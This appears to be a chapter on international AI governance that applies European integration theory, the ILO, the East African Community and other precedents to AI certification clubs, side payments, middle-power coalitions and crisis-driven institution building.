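Robert Trager and colleagues proposed another link in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies or models. A country would receive a certificate if its regulator enforced the international standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.

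The advantage is that the international body needs no power to fine a company or enter a laboratory. National regulators do that work, and other countries' customs and export officials impose the penalty. Aviation already works somewhat like this. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator lowered Mexico's rating after finding that its oversight fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The airlines that lost business had reason to press their government for reform, the kind of domestic pressure neofunctionalists look for.

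AI would be harder to police at the border than aircraft. A plane has a registration number, but customs officers cannot tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a car part. Bans on AI services themselves would be easier to enforce. Importing states would also have to explain to the World Trade Organization why they treated similar products differently, probably by citing its exceptions for security or public safety.

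The greater difficulty is deciding whose market would count. The scheme gives most power to large importers, and the EU is the obvious first member, since it already makes foreign developers obey the AI Act. But the United States could respond by linking the scheme to other issues. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In December the United States suspended a technology partnership with Britain, which included cooperation on AI, after disagreements about food standards and a tax on digital services. Members would have to value an EU certification scheme enough to stay in it under such pressure.

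The scheme would be easier to start if American developers gained from it. Certification could replace separate approvals in each country, and it would help American companies that had already passed strict tests at home by keeping out less careful competitors. If the United States joined, uncertified countries would lose access to most of the world's best chips and to its richest markets. Without the United States, the club could still set conditions for its own market, but it could not offer chips as a reward.

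### Sharing models or revenue

Claire Dennis and colleagues, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), distinguish between sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to finished systems, and the money made from AI. They suggest that sharing these benefits could encourage countries to cooperate on AI governance. Each form leaves the recipient in a different bargaining position. A country that receives computing power may eventually train its own models, one that receives access depends on the supplier, and one that receives money can spend it on something else.

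Access is the cheapest side payment for a leading state to offer. Once a model exists, serving another million users costs only the computing power, and the supplier can cut off a country that breaks its promises. The recipient will worry about being cut off, especially after the access restrictions and the assessment order of mid-2026, so the supplier can trade access for a binding commitment only if it gives up some of its freedom to withdraw that access.

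Promises of revenue raise a different problem, since they may be unenforceable by the time large sums are due. The best-known plan, the Windfall Clause (2020), would have AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In one illustrative schedule, a company gives away nothing until its annual profit exceeds 0.1 per cent of world economic output, now about $117 billion, and then 1 per cent of the next portion, so a company with a profit of $200 billion would pay about $0.8 billion. The rate rises to 50 per cent only at profits no company has ever come near. A company that profitable might be too powerful for anyone to make it pay, so a government asked to accept inspections today should not value the promise very highly.

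A country could instead ask for something earlier, such as shares in the leading companies, a data centre on its territory or a fund that the companies pay into every year. Each would be worth something even if the later windfall never came. The Blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues gives middle powers another reason to ask soon. It warns that they are running out of time to build competitive models together, and without that possibility they would lose their outside option.

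In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named a target of $3 billion for the UN's planned Global Fund for AI. Neither the fund nor China's World AI Cooperation Organization ties its benefits to safety commitments. Such benefits may build goodwill, but they cannot secure compliance unless the provider attaches conditions and is prepared to stop providing them.

### Transfers that cannot be taken back

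In the repeated game, a cheated state can punish the other by ending cooperation only if it still has something to withhold. An exporter can stop future deliveries of chips, but those already in use will keep working for years. Copied model weights last even longer, and the exporter cannot take back the skills that engineers acquire. Remote access is easiest to end, since the supplier can close the account the same day.

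The giving side wants to be able to reverse transfers that the receiving side wants to keep, so they usually compromise on a long schedule of small exchanges. The supplier might release chips every quarter as inspectors confirm compliance, much as France consented to the next tariff stage once it had its farm policy. No single delivery would then be worth breaking the agreement for. This works less well if a sudden advance could make one stolen model or one secret training run decisive, because the supplier would not have a chance to respond.

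### Rewarding threats

Side payments may encourage governments to make trouble. Greece gained from threatening to block enlargement, and Spain later used the same method to defend what it had won. A country that expects a reward for accepting AI inspections might first invite unregulated developers to settle there, or exaggerate its objections to get a larger payment. Something similar happened with nuclear weapons in 1994, when the United States promised North Korea two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year for freezing its plutonium programme. The arrangement collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

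Arthur Stein's work on linkage separates packages that both sides want from those that one side imposes by threat. He treated the United States and its allies as a case where linkage could rest on a threat even among friends. The same package may look like a fair exchange to one side and blackmail to the other. For example, if the United States offers chips in exchange for inspections, a buyer is better off than with no chips but may remember that it could buy them freely before the restrictions.

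Fixed criteria for side payments reduce governments' incentive to threaten vetoes. After 1988, a region with income below 75 per cent of the Community average qualified for the main structural fund whether or not its government had threatened to block an agreement. An AI fund could likewise pay every country that passed an inspection, according to its income and population. Governments would still use vetoes to influence the criteria, as Spain did when it demanded a higher threshold because enlargement lowered the average, but a small country could claim its share without threatening one.

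### Payments too small for the leaders

Side payments work best on states that need the money, and this is their most serious limit. The four poorest EU members received 2.9 per cent of their national income in 1999. If the United States demanded the same share, it would need to receive nearly $900 billion a year. The $3 billion the UN hopes for would not influence the United States. The largest American technology companies invested around $400 billion in 2025, largely in AI, because they expected to earn far more.

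Side payments could still bring many other states into an agreement. A country with few chips and no frontier developer gives up little by banning dangerous training runs, so an offer of technical training, computing power or access to models might be enough to persuade it. The leading AI states would benefit indirectly, because the limits they observe would be worth less if developers could move to a country without them.

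The two leaders would have to compensate each other in kind, mainly with limits that the other could verify. Each could also offer things the other lacks, such as chips from one and rare earths from the other. In the worked example, state 2 gained 6 from chips and lost only 2 from inspection. If a leader thought that accepting limits would mean losing a decisive advantage, that loss might be 200, and no quantity of chips or minerals would make up for it. Linkage could then settle the smaller disagreements around a treaty, but only if the leaders already wanted the limit itself.

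## Whether the theories hold outside Europe, and for which states

The governments that traded farm policy for tariff cuts in the 1950s were neighbours with similar economies, elected parliaments and independent courts. The United States and China have much less in common, and the members of the United Nations have less still. Ernst Haas built neofunctionalism on the European case, and he doubted early on that it would hold for states with so little in common.

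### Haas on the "universal process"

In a 1961 article, *The European and the Universal Process*, Haas asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels would also work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at UN headquarters in New York. He also considered whether European progress might bring integration elsewhere without anyone copying Europe.

His answer was mostly no. He attributed Europe's success to industrial economies, freely competing interest groups, and parties that resembled those across the border. A German trade unionist could find a Belgian counterpart who wanted much the same things. Without these conditions, governments could still cooperate, but they would usually split the difference or settle for what the least willing would accept. Other regions might integrate for their own reasons, but he wrote, in a passage that Ruggie and colleagues quote, that they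 would not demonstrate "any universal 'law of integration' deduced from the European example".

In his encyclopaedia article, written a few years later, Haas puts more weight on similarity than on democracy. He thought one-party states with a shared ideology could integrate too, and he saw an integrated communist Eastern Europe taking shape. This forecast failed. Romania resisted a Soviet proposal for common economic planning in the early 1960s because it did not want to remain a supplier of food and raw materials. Comecon, the Soviet-led economic organisation, dissolved in 1991.

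In the same article, Haas was pessimistic about organisations whose members differ greatly in power, wealth and political system. He expected the members to defend their sovereignty and agree on little else, unless "a sudden realization of common danger" changed their minds. A worldwide AI body would have such members, so on Haas's theory it would have little chance of growing by small steps. MIRI's proposed treaty relies on the exception he allowed.

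### Forty years of labour conventions

Ernst Haas examined integration at the global level in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), a study of the International Labour Organization (ILO). Governments founded the ILO in 1919 to set standards on matters such as working hours and child labour. Haas chose the ILO for its long history and because workers' welfare was close to the concerns that had driven integration in Europe, according to Peter Haas, Ruggie and colleagues' (2008) introduction to a reissue of the book.

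The ILO was also a favourable case because it already gave interest groups a say in a common institution, which neofunctionalists expected them to demand. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each delegate votes separately.

Haas coded the record of more than forty years of ILO conventions and, as Ruggie and colleagues report, found few of the consequences his theory predicted. The organisation had produced a substantial body of labour law and encouraged a network of unions and other associations. But governments, employers and workers did not share enough interests or beliefs to give it larger goals, so its officials had little room to lead. Haas concluded that the ILO could not overcome its members' national politics.

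The ILO alone is weak evidence. Haas had planned to compare it with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, but he left Geneva early because his son fell ill. His later work supports the same conclusion, however, finding that UN peacekeeping had decayed over time and that most other fields of global cooperation he studied remained encapsulated.

The ILO's procedure also has a weakness that an AI body might copy. Two-thirds of the delegates can adopt a convention, but it binds only the states that later ratify it. The United States has ratified 14 of the more than 190 conventions, and it was outside the organisation from 1977 to 1980. In an AI body with the same procedure, governments could vote for strict standards and never apply them. Giving developers and scientists their own votes would improve the discussion, but it would not make the United States or China ratify.

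### Why Haas called the theory obsolescent

In 1975 Haas published a short book, *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. Ruggie and colleagues say the simple reason he lost faith in the theory was Charles de Gaulle, a single determined president who had stopped the gradual growth of the Commission's authority. Haas gave a broader explanation in *Turbulent fields and the theory of regional integration* (1976), which identified three assumptions that no longer described how governments behaved.

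Integration theorists had assumed that integration would end in a definable set of common institutions, that a government choosing between a regional partner and an outsider would favor the partner, and that governments would proceed through small, separate decisions. According to Haas, European governments had increasingly faced problems since 1968 that a customs union could not solve and that tied them to countries outside the Community. They were trying to deal with several connected problems at once, and he thought this unlikely to lead to any final set of institutions.

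According to Jeffrey Hart's biographical entry *Haas, Ernst B*, the 1975 book also recognized that theorists had applied European spillover to poorer regions where it did not fit. Haas now wanted scholars to treat regional integration as one part of a larger subject, the "changing patterns of interdependence" among states (quoted in Moravcsik's *The Choice for Europe*).

A decade later the Single European Act revived both integration and interest in Haas's theory. Ruggie and colleagues repeat another scholar's remark that Haas had been "wrong about being wrong". That is fair for Europe, but his doubts still apply to AI, particularly about whether states would choose partners over outsiders. A Japanese or French ministry has a good reason to choose a better American model over a partner's weaker one.

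### Nine conditions and the East African Community

Before he lost faith, Haas tried to specify when the European process would work elsewhere. In *Economics and Differential Patterns of Political Integration*, Haas and Schmitter (1964) asked whether economic union automatically leads to political unity. They proposed nine conditions for judging a union's prospects, of which four concern the members beforehand, two the founding agreement, and three what happens afterwards.

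The East African Community, which Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda formed in 1967, is a useful case because its members began with more in common than the Six had in 1957. The ratings in the table are judgements made in hindsight for this comparison, not Haas and Schmitter's.

| Condition | What it asks | East African Community, 1967–77 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Do members have similar weight in the field? | Low: Kenya had most of the industry |
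| Earlier transactions | Do they already deal with one another a lot? | High: a common market, railways and an airline |
| Pluralism | Can organised groups compete freely in each country? | Low: one-party governments, then military rule in Uganda |
| Elite complementarity | Do leading groups in each country want compatible things? | Low: Kenya favoured private business, Tanzania socialism |
| Governments' purposes | Do governments agree on what the union is for? | Mixed: all wanted industry, but each wanted it at home |
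| Powers of the union | Does the common body have real authority? | Mixed: it ran large services, but the presidents kept the main decisions |
| Decision-making style | Do members settle disputes by enlarging the common task? | Low: the presidents stopped meeting |
| Later transactions | Does exchange among members grow? | Low: members' trade with one another lost importance |
| Adaptability | Do governments respond to a crisis together? | Low: each took over its own part of the services |

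The three countries had inherited their common market and services from British rule. In 1963 they planned a federation and then dropped it. Haas thought that national feeling and local economic growth had reduced what their leaders expected to gain from it.

The 1967 treaty was meant to save the market by compensating the poorer partners. Tanzania and Uganda could tax certain Kenyan manufactures, and a new development bank was to direct 38.75 per cent of its lending to each of them and 22.5 per cent to Kenya. Kenya still attracted much of the new industry.

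In January 1971 Idi Amin seized power in Uganda. President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania refused to sit with him, so the Community's highest body, which consisted of the three presidents, never met again. Officials kept the services going for several years while the members quarrelled over who owed what. Early in 1977 the common airline broke up and Tanzania closed its border with Kenya. The Community collapsed that summer when the members failed to agree on a budget.

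The Community did best on trade and shared services, which functionalists would have considered the most promising foundation. It failed because its governments had incompatible plans and no way to decide anything when two presidents would not meet. The AI safety institutes could likewise develop excellent common methods and then be unable to use them because leaders had quarreled.

The nine conditions can explain a failure more easily than they can predict an outcome. Nobody has established how much each one matters, so a group with mixed ratings could succeed or fail. Latin America, the region for which Haas and Schmitter made their projections, soon disappointed integrationists. Wionczek's *The Rise and the Decline of Latin American Economic Integration* (1970) contrasted the great expectations of the late 1950s with the poor state of the free trade association ten years later. War between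 El Salvador and Honduras in 1969 crippled the Central American Common Market, though it had revived by the time Seligson's *Popular Support for Regional Economic Integration in Latin America* described it as "once moribund".

Sebesta complains that Haas had only a cursory knowledge of Latin America, and doubts that abstract theories can capture integration at all. But Mattli (2005) thinks that several of Haas's insights "travel well". Mattli had argued in a 1999 book that a successful union also needs a leading state that can coordinate the others and compensate those that lose. Kenya was the richest of the three East African partners, but it was too poor to do this.

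### Seventy-six organisations

*A Theory of International Organization* (Hooghe, Lenz and Marks, 2019) covers a much larger sample of 76 organisations between 1950 and 2010. The researchers measured authority as delegation and pooling, using annual scores from *Measuring International Authority* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017), which were compiled from each body's rules. The scores cover six kinds of decision: policy, constitutional change, the budget, financial compliance, admitting members and suspending them. For each kind, the researchers recorded who set the agenda, who took the final decision, whether it bound the members, whether states had to ratify it and how disputes were settled.

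They then divided the organisations by purpose. A general-purpose organisation, such as the EU or the Andean Community, has an open-ended treaty and deals with whatever problems its members come to share. A task-specific one, such as the World Customs Organization, has a treaty that defines its job in advance. To measure how much the members had in common, the researchers combined religion, culture, geography, political regime and legal tradition.

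The median general-purpose organisation had ten members, and the median task-specific organisation had 110. General-purpose organisations took on an average of 6.2 additional policies between their founding and 2010, compared with about one for task-specific organisations. Members of general-purpose organisations also had more in common, with an average score of 0.59 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.26 for task-specific organisations.

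In this account, shared norms affect authority indirectly. Governments that trust one another's intentions are willing to sign an open-ended treaty, which lets the organisation take on new tasks. As the tasks multiply, deciding everything unanimously becomes harder, so members turn to majority votes and independent officials. Hooghe and colleagues report that shared norms and the type of treaty together explain more than half the variation in how many policies an organisation covers.

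Part of this result is unsurprising. Adding members makes almost any group more diverse, and governments sign open-ended treaties because they expect to add tasks. The sample also comes from a single period, when the United States was dominant and there was no world war. Hooghe and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not hold after that period ends. Still, the difference between about six new policies and one is large enough to take seriously.

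A worldwide AI body would almost certainly be task-specific, so its founders should not count on it becoming stronger over time. If they want inspectors, they should write inspection into the first treaty, as Euratom's founders did. A narrow body can be strong, but on this evidence it tends to keep its original task. Hooghe and colleagues allow an exception when the problem spreads into new fields. AI may be such a problem, since a body that began by testing chatbots would soon face questions about medicine, finance and weapons.

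Later research is somewhat encouraging about institutions that mix democracies with autocracies. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, studied 40 organisations from 1950 to 2019. General-purpose bodies with more democratic members tended to have more majority voting and to give outside groups more access. In task-specific bodies, the share of democracies made no difference to design. Autocrats have less to fear from a body that cannot expand into elections or policing. China's political system may therefore be less of an obstacle to a narrow treaty on compute than the nine conditions suggest.

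### Four possible AI groupings

The table below applies the nine conditions to four groups that might found an AI institution. "US allies" includes the United States itself. The last group would be middle powers, including EU members and some non-democracies. As far as the published literature shows, no one has applied the conditions to AI before. All 36 ratings are judgements, and the last three rows are forecasts because none of these unions exists.

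| Condition | United States and China | All UN members | US allies | Neither superpower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Mixed: both build leading models, but the US has far more compute | Low: most members have hardly any compute | Low: the US outweighs the rest together | High: no member dominates |
| Earlier transactions | Mixed: large trade, but controls on chips | Low: a few countries do most of the AI trade | High: allies buy American models and help make the chips | Mixed: much trade, but members buy most AI from outside |
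| Pluralism | Low: China allows no independent parties or unions | Low: many members restrict organised groups | High: nearly all are democracies | Mixed: depends on whom it admits |
| Elite complementarity | Low: each side's leaders treat the other as the main rival | Low: leaders disagree on rights, security and trade | Mixed: shared defence, but quarrels over digital rules | Mixed: all fear dependence, but some favour industry over safety |
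| Governments' purposes | Low: no agreed aim | Low: some want aid, others binding limits | Low: Washington rejects the oversight that several allies want | Mixed: many want binding rules but have signed weaker ones |
| Powers of the union | Low: each would insist on a veto | Low: existing UN bodies only advise | Low: Washington prefers its own controls | Mixed: EU members accept common enforcement, others do not |
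| Decision-making style | Low: leaders trade concessions and suspend them | Low: consensus favours the least willing | Mixed: experts cooperate well, leaders less so | Mixed: EU members are used to voting together |
| Later transactions | Mixed: looser controls would help, but both want substitutes | Mixed: many would gain access, from a tiny base | High: secure access would increase sales | Mixed: members could share compute but would still import chips |
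| Adaptability | Low: crises have led to retaliation and truces | Low: any deeper commitment needs too many governments | Mixed: old alliances, but policy changes with each president | Mixed: the EU has deepened in a crisis, others have no record |

If a high rating counts for two points and a mixed one for one, the United States and China score 3 out of 18, the UN 1, US allies 9 and the middle powers 10. The one-point difference between US allies and the middle powers is not meaningful, but both groups would still score higher than the others if a few ratings changed.

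The groups of states best placed to integrate therefore do not control the technology. The United States and China have most of the world's compute but meet most of the conditions for integration poorly. Adding the other UN members would make a body more legitimate but harder to integrate further.

Haas and Schmitter designed their nine conditions to predict whether an economic union would become a political one. Two rivals can keep a narrow bargain without integrating further. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union would have scored about as badly as the United States and China do, yet they agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, but it never grew into anything larger, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. A low score for the United States and China is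 therefore a reason to expect a treaty of this kind rather than a common authority.

### How the Six outgrew the seven

The best argument for starting with a few willing states is that Europe did so. Scholars call the result differentiated integration, in which some states join a common policy while others stay out or join later. Britain declined to join the Six in the 1950s and proposed a looser free trade area that would include them. France ended talks on the proposal in November 1958.

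Britain then formed the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) with Austria, Denmark, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland. It took effect in May 1960. Its members abolished tariffs on one another's industrial goods, but each kept its own tariffs on goods from the rest of the world. They left out most farm trade and gave the organisation little authority. EFTA succeeded on its own terms, removing industrial tariffs between its members by the end of 1966, eighteen months before the Six completed their customs union.

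Even so, Britain applied to join the Six in August 1961, fifteen months after EFTA began. The Six had the larger market, and their economies were growing by around 5 per cent a year while Britain's grew by about 3. British exporters faced a common tariff that their French and German competitors did not pay. The British government also worried that the Six would make decisions affecting Britain without consulting it. Denmark and Norway applied as well, largely because Britain was their main customer.

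De Gaulle vetoed British entry in 1963 and 1967, so the Community's pull on EFTA members took a long time to work. Britain and Denmark joined in 1973, along with Ireland, which had never belonged to EFTA. Portugal followed in 1986, and Austria, Finland and Sweden in 1995. Haas correctly predicted the direction of this movement in his encyclopaedia article, but he expected the Six to absorb EFTA by the end of the 1960s, which was decades too early.

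Other outsiders accepted the rules without joining. Through the European Economic Area, Norway and Iceland have taken part in the EU's internal market since 1994, and Liechtenstein since 1995. They must apply most of the market's legislation without a vote on it. Mattli found in his 1999 book that countries nearly always applied for membership after their economies had grown more slowly than the members'. An outsider that was doing well had less need to join, as was the case for Norway after it found oil.

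### How Schengen began outside the treaties

In early 1984, lorry drivers blocked roads to protest against delays at Western Europe's borders. That July, France and West Germany agreed to relax checks between them. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, which had already opened their borders to one another, wanted to join. On 14 June 1985, the five countries signed an agreement near the Luxembourg village of Schengen to gradually abolish checks at their common borders.

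They did this outside the Community treaties because the ten members could not agree. Britain in particular wanted to keep checking travellers. A separate treaty did not need Britain's consent, but it also bypassed the Commission's usual role and gave the European Court no authority over the arrangement.

The five needed another treaty, signed in 1990, to settle the difficult questions. If anyone who entered Italy or Spain could travel on to Germany, Germany needed to trust Italian and Spanish border guards. The treaty therefore added common visa rules, police cooperation and a shared database of wanted people and stolen goods. Functional spillover describes this step well. Border checks finally ended among seven countries in March 1995, almost ten years after the first agreement.

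The Treaty of Amsterdam brought the Schengen rules into EU law on 1 May 1999. Britain and Ireland kept their own border controls, while later applicants for EU membership had to accept rules they had not helped write. Norway and Iceland joined the Schengen area without joining the EU. They had shared passport-free travel with the other Nordic countries since the 1950s and would otherwise have lost it when Denmark, Finland and Sweden entered Schengen. By 2025 the area covered 29 countries.

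This was possible because France and West Germany, the two largest continental members, were among the founders, and because all five founders belonged to a larger organisation that could later take over their rules. A small AI coalition might have neither advantage.

### When outsiders have a reason to join

Alkuin Kölliker, who studied differentiated integration in the EU, argued in 2001 that how strongly a policy attracts outsiders depends on what it produces. If members can keep the benefits to themselves, as with passport-free travel, outsiders want to join. If the benefits reach everyone, outsiders can enjoy them without contributing. If members agree to limit competition among themselves, outsiders may gain by staying out, as a low-tax country does when its neighbours agree on a minimum rate.

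Access to an AI market is like passport-free travel, because members can refuse it to outsiders. A limit on training is more like a minimum tax rate, because outsiders can benefit from it without adopting it. If ten countries stopped building more powerful models, the others would be somewhat safer and their developers would have fewer competitors. A coalition that only restrained its own members would therefore give outsiders a reason to stay out.

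Members can change this by penalizing states that don't join. In 1987, 24 states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. It required members to stop importing the chemicals it controlled from non-members, starting in 1990. Every UN member eventually joined. But the United States and the Community, which made most of those chemicals, were members from the start, and a country that refused to join would have lost its main suppliers and customers. The treaty also paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes.

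The coalitions that began without the leading powers have grown, but those powers have not joined. Hooghe and colleagues mention the International Criminal Court as a body with worldwide aims that suffers because states refuse to join. It began work in 2002 and has more than 120 members, but the United States and China are not members. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has more than 160 parties, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack, which suggests that a power outside a treaty can also lead members to leave it.

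### A coalition without the leading developers

A coalition of middle powers, such as Canada, Japan and several European states, would resemble the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) more than the Six, the founding members of the European Community. France and West Germany could offer their neighbours something that no outsider could match, but this coalition could not yet offer its members the best AI models, which are developed elsewhere. The larger market for AI products may be open to the coalition, but each member would still be tempted to make its own arrangement with Washington or Beijing.

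The coalition's main leverage over AI developers would be access to its customers. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year in profit, a quarter of it in coalition countries. To keep that $5 billion, it would accept a testing rule that cost it $1 billion. But if the coalition demanded a limit on training that cost the developer $10 billion by letting a competitor overtake it, the developer would rather give up the coalition's market. The developer would accept such a limit only if it earned more than half of its profit in coalition countries.

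The effect of market pressure also depends on the kind of rule. A developer can sell a specially tested version of a model in Europe and another version elsewhere, but it cannot comply with a training limit only in Europe, because it trains each model once and sells it everywhere. Market pressure is therefore likely to make companies comply with rules on testing and documentation well before it affects how powerful their models are.

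Even then, the companies would comply while their governments stayed outside. In Europe this arrangement sometimes led to membership, because states such as Austria and Sweden disliked following rules on which they had no vote. The United States can instead threaten tariffs or withhold chips until the coalition changes its rules, which Austria could never have done to the Community. China can direct its developers towards customers who do not apply the rules. The coalition would be more likely to attract a large undecided country, such as India or South Korea, that sells to its members and lacks the means to punish them.

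Whether separate groups become rival blocs depends largely on their terms of membership. Relations between EFTA and the Community stayed good because most of their members were military allies and no member had to give up its trade with the other group. In 1972 and 1973 the Community signed free trade agreements with the EFTA countries that were not joining it. Comecon was much more closed, because the Soviet Union treated members' ties with the West as a security matter.

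AI diplomacy has features of both. The Paris Call and the Shanghai organisation have attracted different states, but neither requires its members to reject the other. The danger would increase if a supplier made access to its models or chips conditional on staying out of a rival's organisation. Incompatible safety tests would have a similar effect more slowly, because developers would have to choose which market to prepare for.

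A coalition that wanted to stay open could admit any country that met published criteria, without giving each existing member a veto. Hooghe and colleagues found that 31 of 44 task-specific organisations admit new members by majority vote, while 28 of 32 general-purpose ones require unanimity. De Gaulle's two vetoes show how long a single member can keep an applicant out. The coalition could also recognise test results from laboratories outside it, including Chinese and American ones, if its own experts could repeat the tests.

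These choices would make it easier for the superpowers to join later, but would not give them a reason to. For that, membership would have to offer something they could not get outside, and a coalition without leading developers has little to offer besides access to its customers. The most useful addition might be a method that both governments trusted, because neither had designed it, for verifying a limit on training.

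## Whether crises build institutions, and how fast

A coalition of middle powers can offer the United States and China little reason to join, but a serious accident might give them one. Haas allowed for this when he wrote that a sudden shared danger could change the minds of states with little in common. Some of Europe's crises led governments to accept more joint authority, while others led them to close their borders.

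### Failing forward

Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier studied the euro in *Failing Forward?* (2016) and found a repeating cycle. Governments that want different things agree on a common institution that is too weak for its task, and its gaps later help cause a crisis. The crisis forces them to strengthen the institution, but again by less than the task requires, which leads to the next crisis.

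The theory combines two older ones, as *Failing forward?* (Jones, Kelemen and Meunier, 2021) explains. Liberal intergovernmentalism explains each round of bargaining, in which governments defend national interests and the most reluctant ones limit what is agreed. Neofunctionalism explains what happens between the rounds, when an unfinished arrangement breaks down and the officials who run it press for more power. Jones, Kelemen and Meunier were first puzzled that many European leaders adopted emergency measures they knew would not last.

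Jones and colleagues expect the cycle to follow a crisis that affects many members, is unfamiliar and threatens the survival of the common arrangement. It is also more likely where common institutions already have some but not all of the power and would be hard to dismantle. They compare governments in this position to a driver stranded in the middle of a junction, who goes forward because reversing is harder.

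One objection is that critics can call almost any institution incomplete, so the theory might fit every case. Jones and colleagues reply that an institution is incomplete relative to the problem it was meant to solve, and that what matters is whether decision-makers come to see it as incomplete. This partly answers the objection, but people often reach that view only after the crisis. Jones and colleagues also list a case in which the EU did not fail forward. It did little to strengthen its defences when the Hungarian and Polish governments attacked the rule of law.

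### The euro and the banking union

When the euro began in 1999, the European Central Bank took charge of monetary policy, but governments kept control of budgets and banks. According to Good Authority's *Is Europe failing or is it failing forward*, one reason governments wanted to keep control of banks is that banks can provide cheap loans to industries that politicians favour.

After the 2008 crash, governments borrowed heavily to rescue their banks. The banks held large amounts of government debt, so doubts about a government weakened its banks, and weak banks increased the doubts about the government. According to Kollárik (2026), in *European Financial Governance after the Global Crisis*, this loop turned a banking problem into a threat to the euro.

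Governments' first response, in 2010, was to create a European system of financial supervision that left most of the work to national authorities. In June 2012, with Spain and Italy in trouble, leaders agreed on a common supervisor within the European Central Bank. They later added a common procedure for closing failed banks, with a fund that the banks pay for. The Commission proposed the missing part, common deposit insurance, in November 2015. Governments still had not agreed to it when Kollárik published in June 2026.

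Kollárik presents the banking union as spillover that depended on political support, and concedes that theories centred on governments explain the budget reforms better. His account describes the sequence of events well but is less useful for prediction, because his list of possible political triggers includes parties, companies, financial markets, the media and public opinion, and at least one of these favours more integration in almost any crisis.

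### Why the migration crisis ended differently

In 2015 the number of people seeking asylum in the EU doubled to nearly 1.3 million. European rules normally made the country where they arrived responsible for them, and Greece could not cope. By June 2017 governments had moved only an eighth of the 160,000 people they had promised to relocate. Several states restored border checks. The Commission wanted to let Frontex, the EU's border agency, send guards to a member's border without that member's consent, but the Council and the European Parliament did not accept this. The EU instead promised Turkey money to stop people from setting out.

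Schimmelfennig, in *European Integration (Theory) in Times of Crisis*, compares the two crises because they began similarly. In both, an outside shock exposed gaps that governments had left, governments argued over how to share the burden, and voters were angry. He attributes the different results mainly to the cost of reversing integration. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS estimated that leaving the euro would cost a weak member 40 to 50 per cent of its GDP in the first year, and Germany 20 to 25 per cent. The most pessimistic estimate for ending passport-free travel was 0.2 per cent a year. These estimates are rough, but even a large error would leave a large difference between them.

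The second difference was that the euro area had an institution able to act, the European Central Bank. In July 2012 its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. Schimmelfennig credits this promise, more than the governments' rescue fund, with calming the markets for good. Frontex and the EU's asylum office had neither the money nor the legal powers to do anything comparable.

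Biermann, Guérin and colleagues offered a rival explanation in 2019, based on liberal intergovernmentalism. In the euro crisis governments disagreed about who should pay, but they all needed a joint solution. In the migration crisis the countries with few arrivals were content with the existing rules and could leave the others to manage. Germany could in theory have threatened to close its borders to countries that refused to take in refugees, but the threat would not have been credible because Germany wanted open borders too.

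Schimmelfennig accepts most of this explanation but objects that it does not show why the euro governments needed one another so badly, which resulted from sharing a currency. His account is better over several decades, but the simpler one may be enough for a first AI crisis, since no earlier AI agreement has tied governments together.

Jachtenfuchs and Genschel (2018), in *From market integration to core state powers*, see the eurozone and refugee crises as more similar than different. Both concerned core state powers, which they argue made it unfeasible to share risks and burdens centrally. The lack of common deposit insurance and the deal with Turkey support this argument, but the transfer of bank supervision to the European Central Bank is harder to reconcile with it.

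The contrast has also weakened with time. In 2019 the EU gave Frontex its own uniformed corps, and in 2024 it adopted rules that require every member to help countries under pressure by accepting asylum-seekers, paying or giving other support. The migration crisis may therefore have been a slow case of failing forward. But even this partial step took nine years, and the theory sets no deadline, so any lack of reform can be explained as a delay.

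### The recovery fund of 2020

The pandemic tested the euro area again. In May 2020 France and Germany proposed that the Commission borrow on behalf of all members. In July the heads of government agreed on a €750 billion recovery fund, including €390 billion in grants. Germany had refused to share debt during the euro crisis, and many northern voters still disliked sending money south.

Scholars disagree about how far this went. In the collection that Jones and colleagues introduce, Martin Rhodes argues that leaders acted creatively and went well beyond the lowest common denominator. David Howarth and Lucia Quaglia think governments wasted their best chance to give the euro a proper common budget, because the fund was too small, did not address the currency's imbalances and was officially temporary. The fund's timetable favours the second view, since the last payments are due by the end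 of December 2026 and governments have not made the arrangement permanent. But governments have now borrowed together on a large scale, which makes it easier to propose doing so again.

The Commission could already borrow a little, and that spring it gained support for borrowing more to protect jobs. So when governments debated who should issue the common debt, they did not have to create a new institution.

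### Four conditions, applied to AI

These cases suggest that a crisis is likely to deepen cooperation when a common institution already exists, going back would be damaging, most members share the losses, and a common body can act before governments agree. The table applies these four conditions to the European crises and to two AI incidents of 2026. The judgements about AI are inferences, since scholars developed these explanations for the EU.

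| | Euro | Migration | Pandemic | Medicare breach | Weak cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior institution | Strong | Weak | Strong | None with powers | Technical standards only |
| Cost of going back | Very high | Low | High | None, as there was no agreement | High for anyone who leaves common standards |
| Shared losses | Yes | Uneven | Yes | No, mainly Australia's | Potentially worldwide |
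| Common body able to act | Central bank | No | Commission | No | No |
| Common authority gained | Much | Little at first | Some, temporary | None | None so far |

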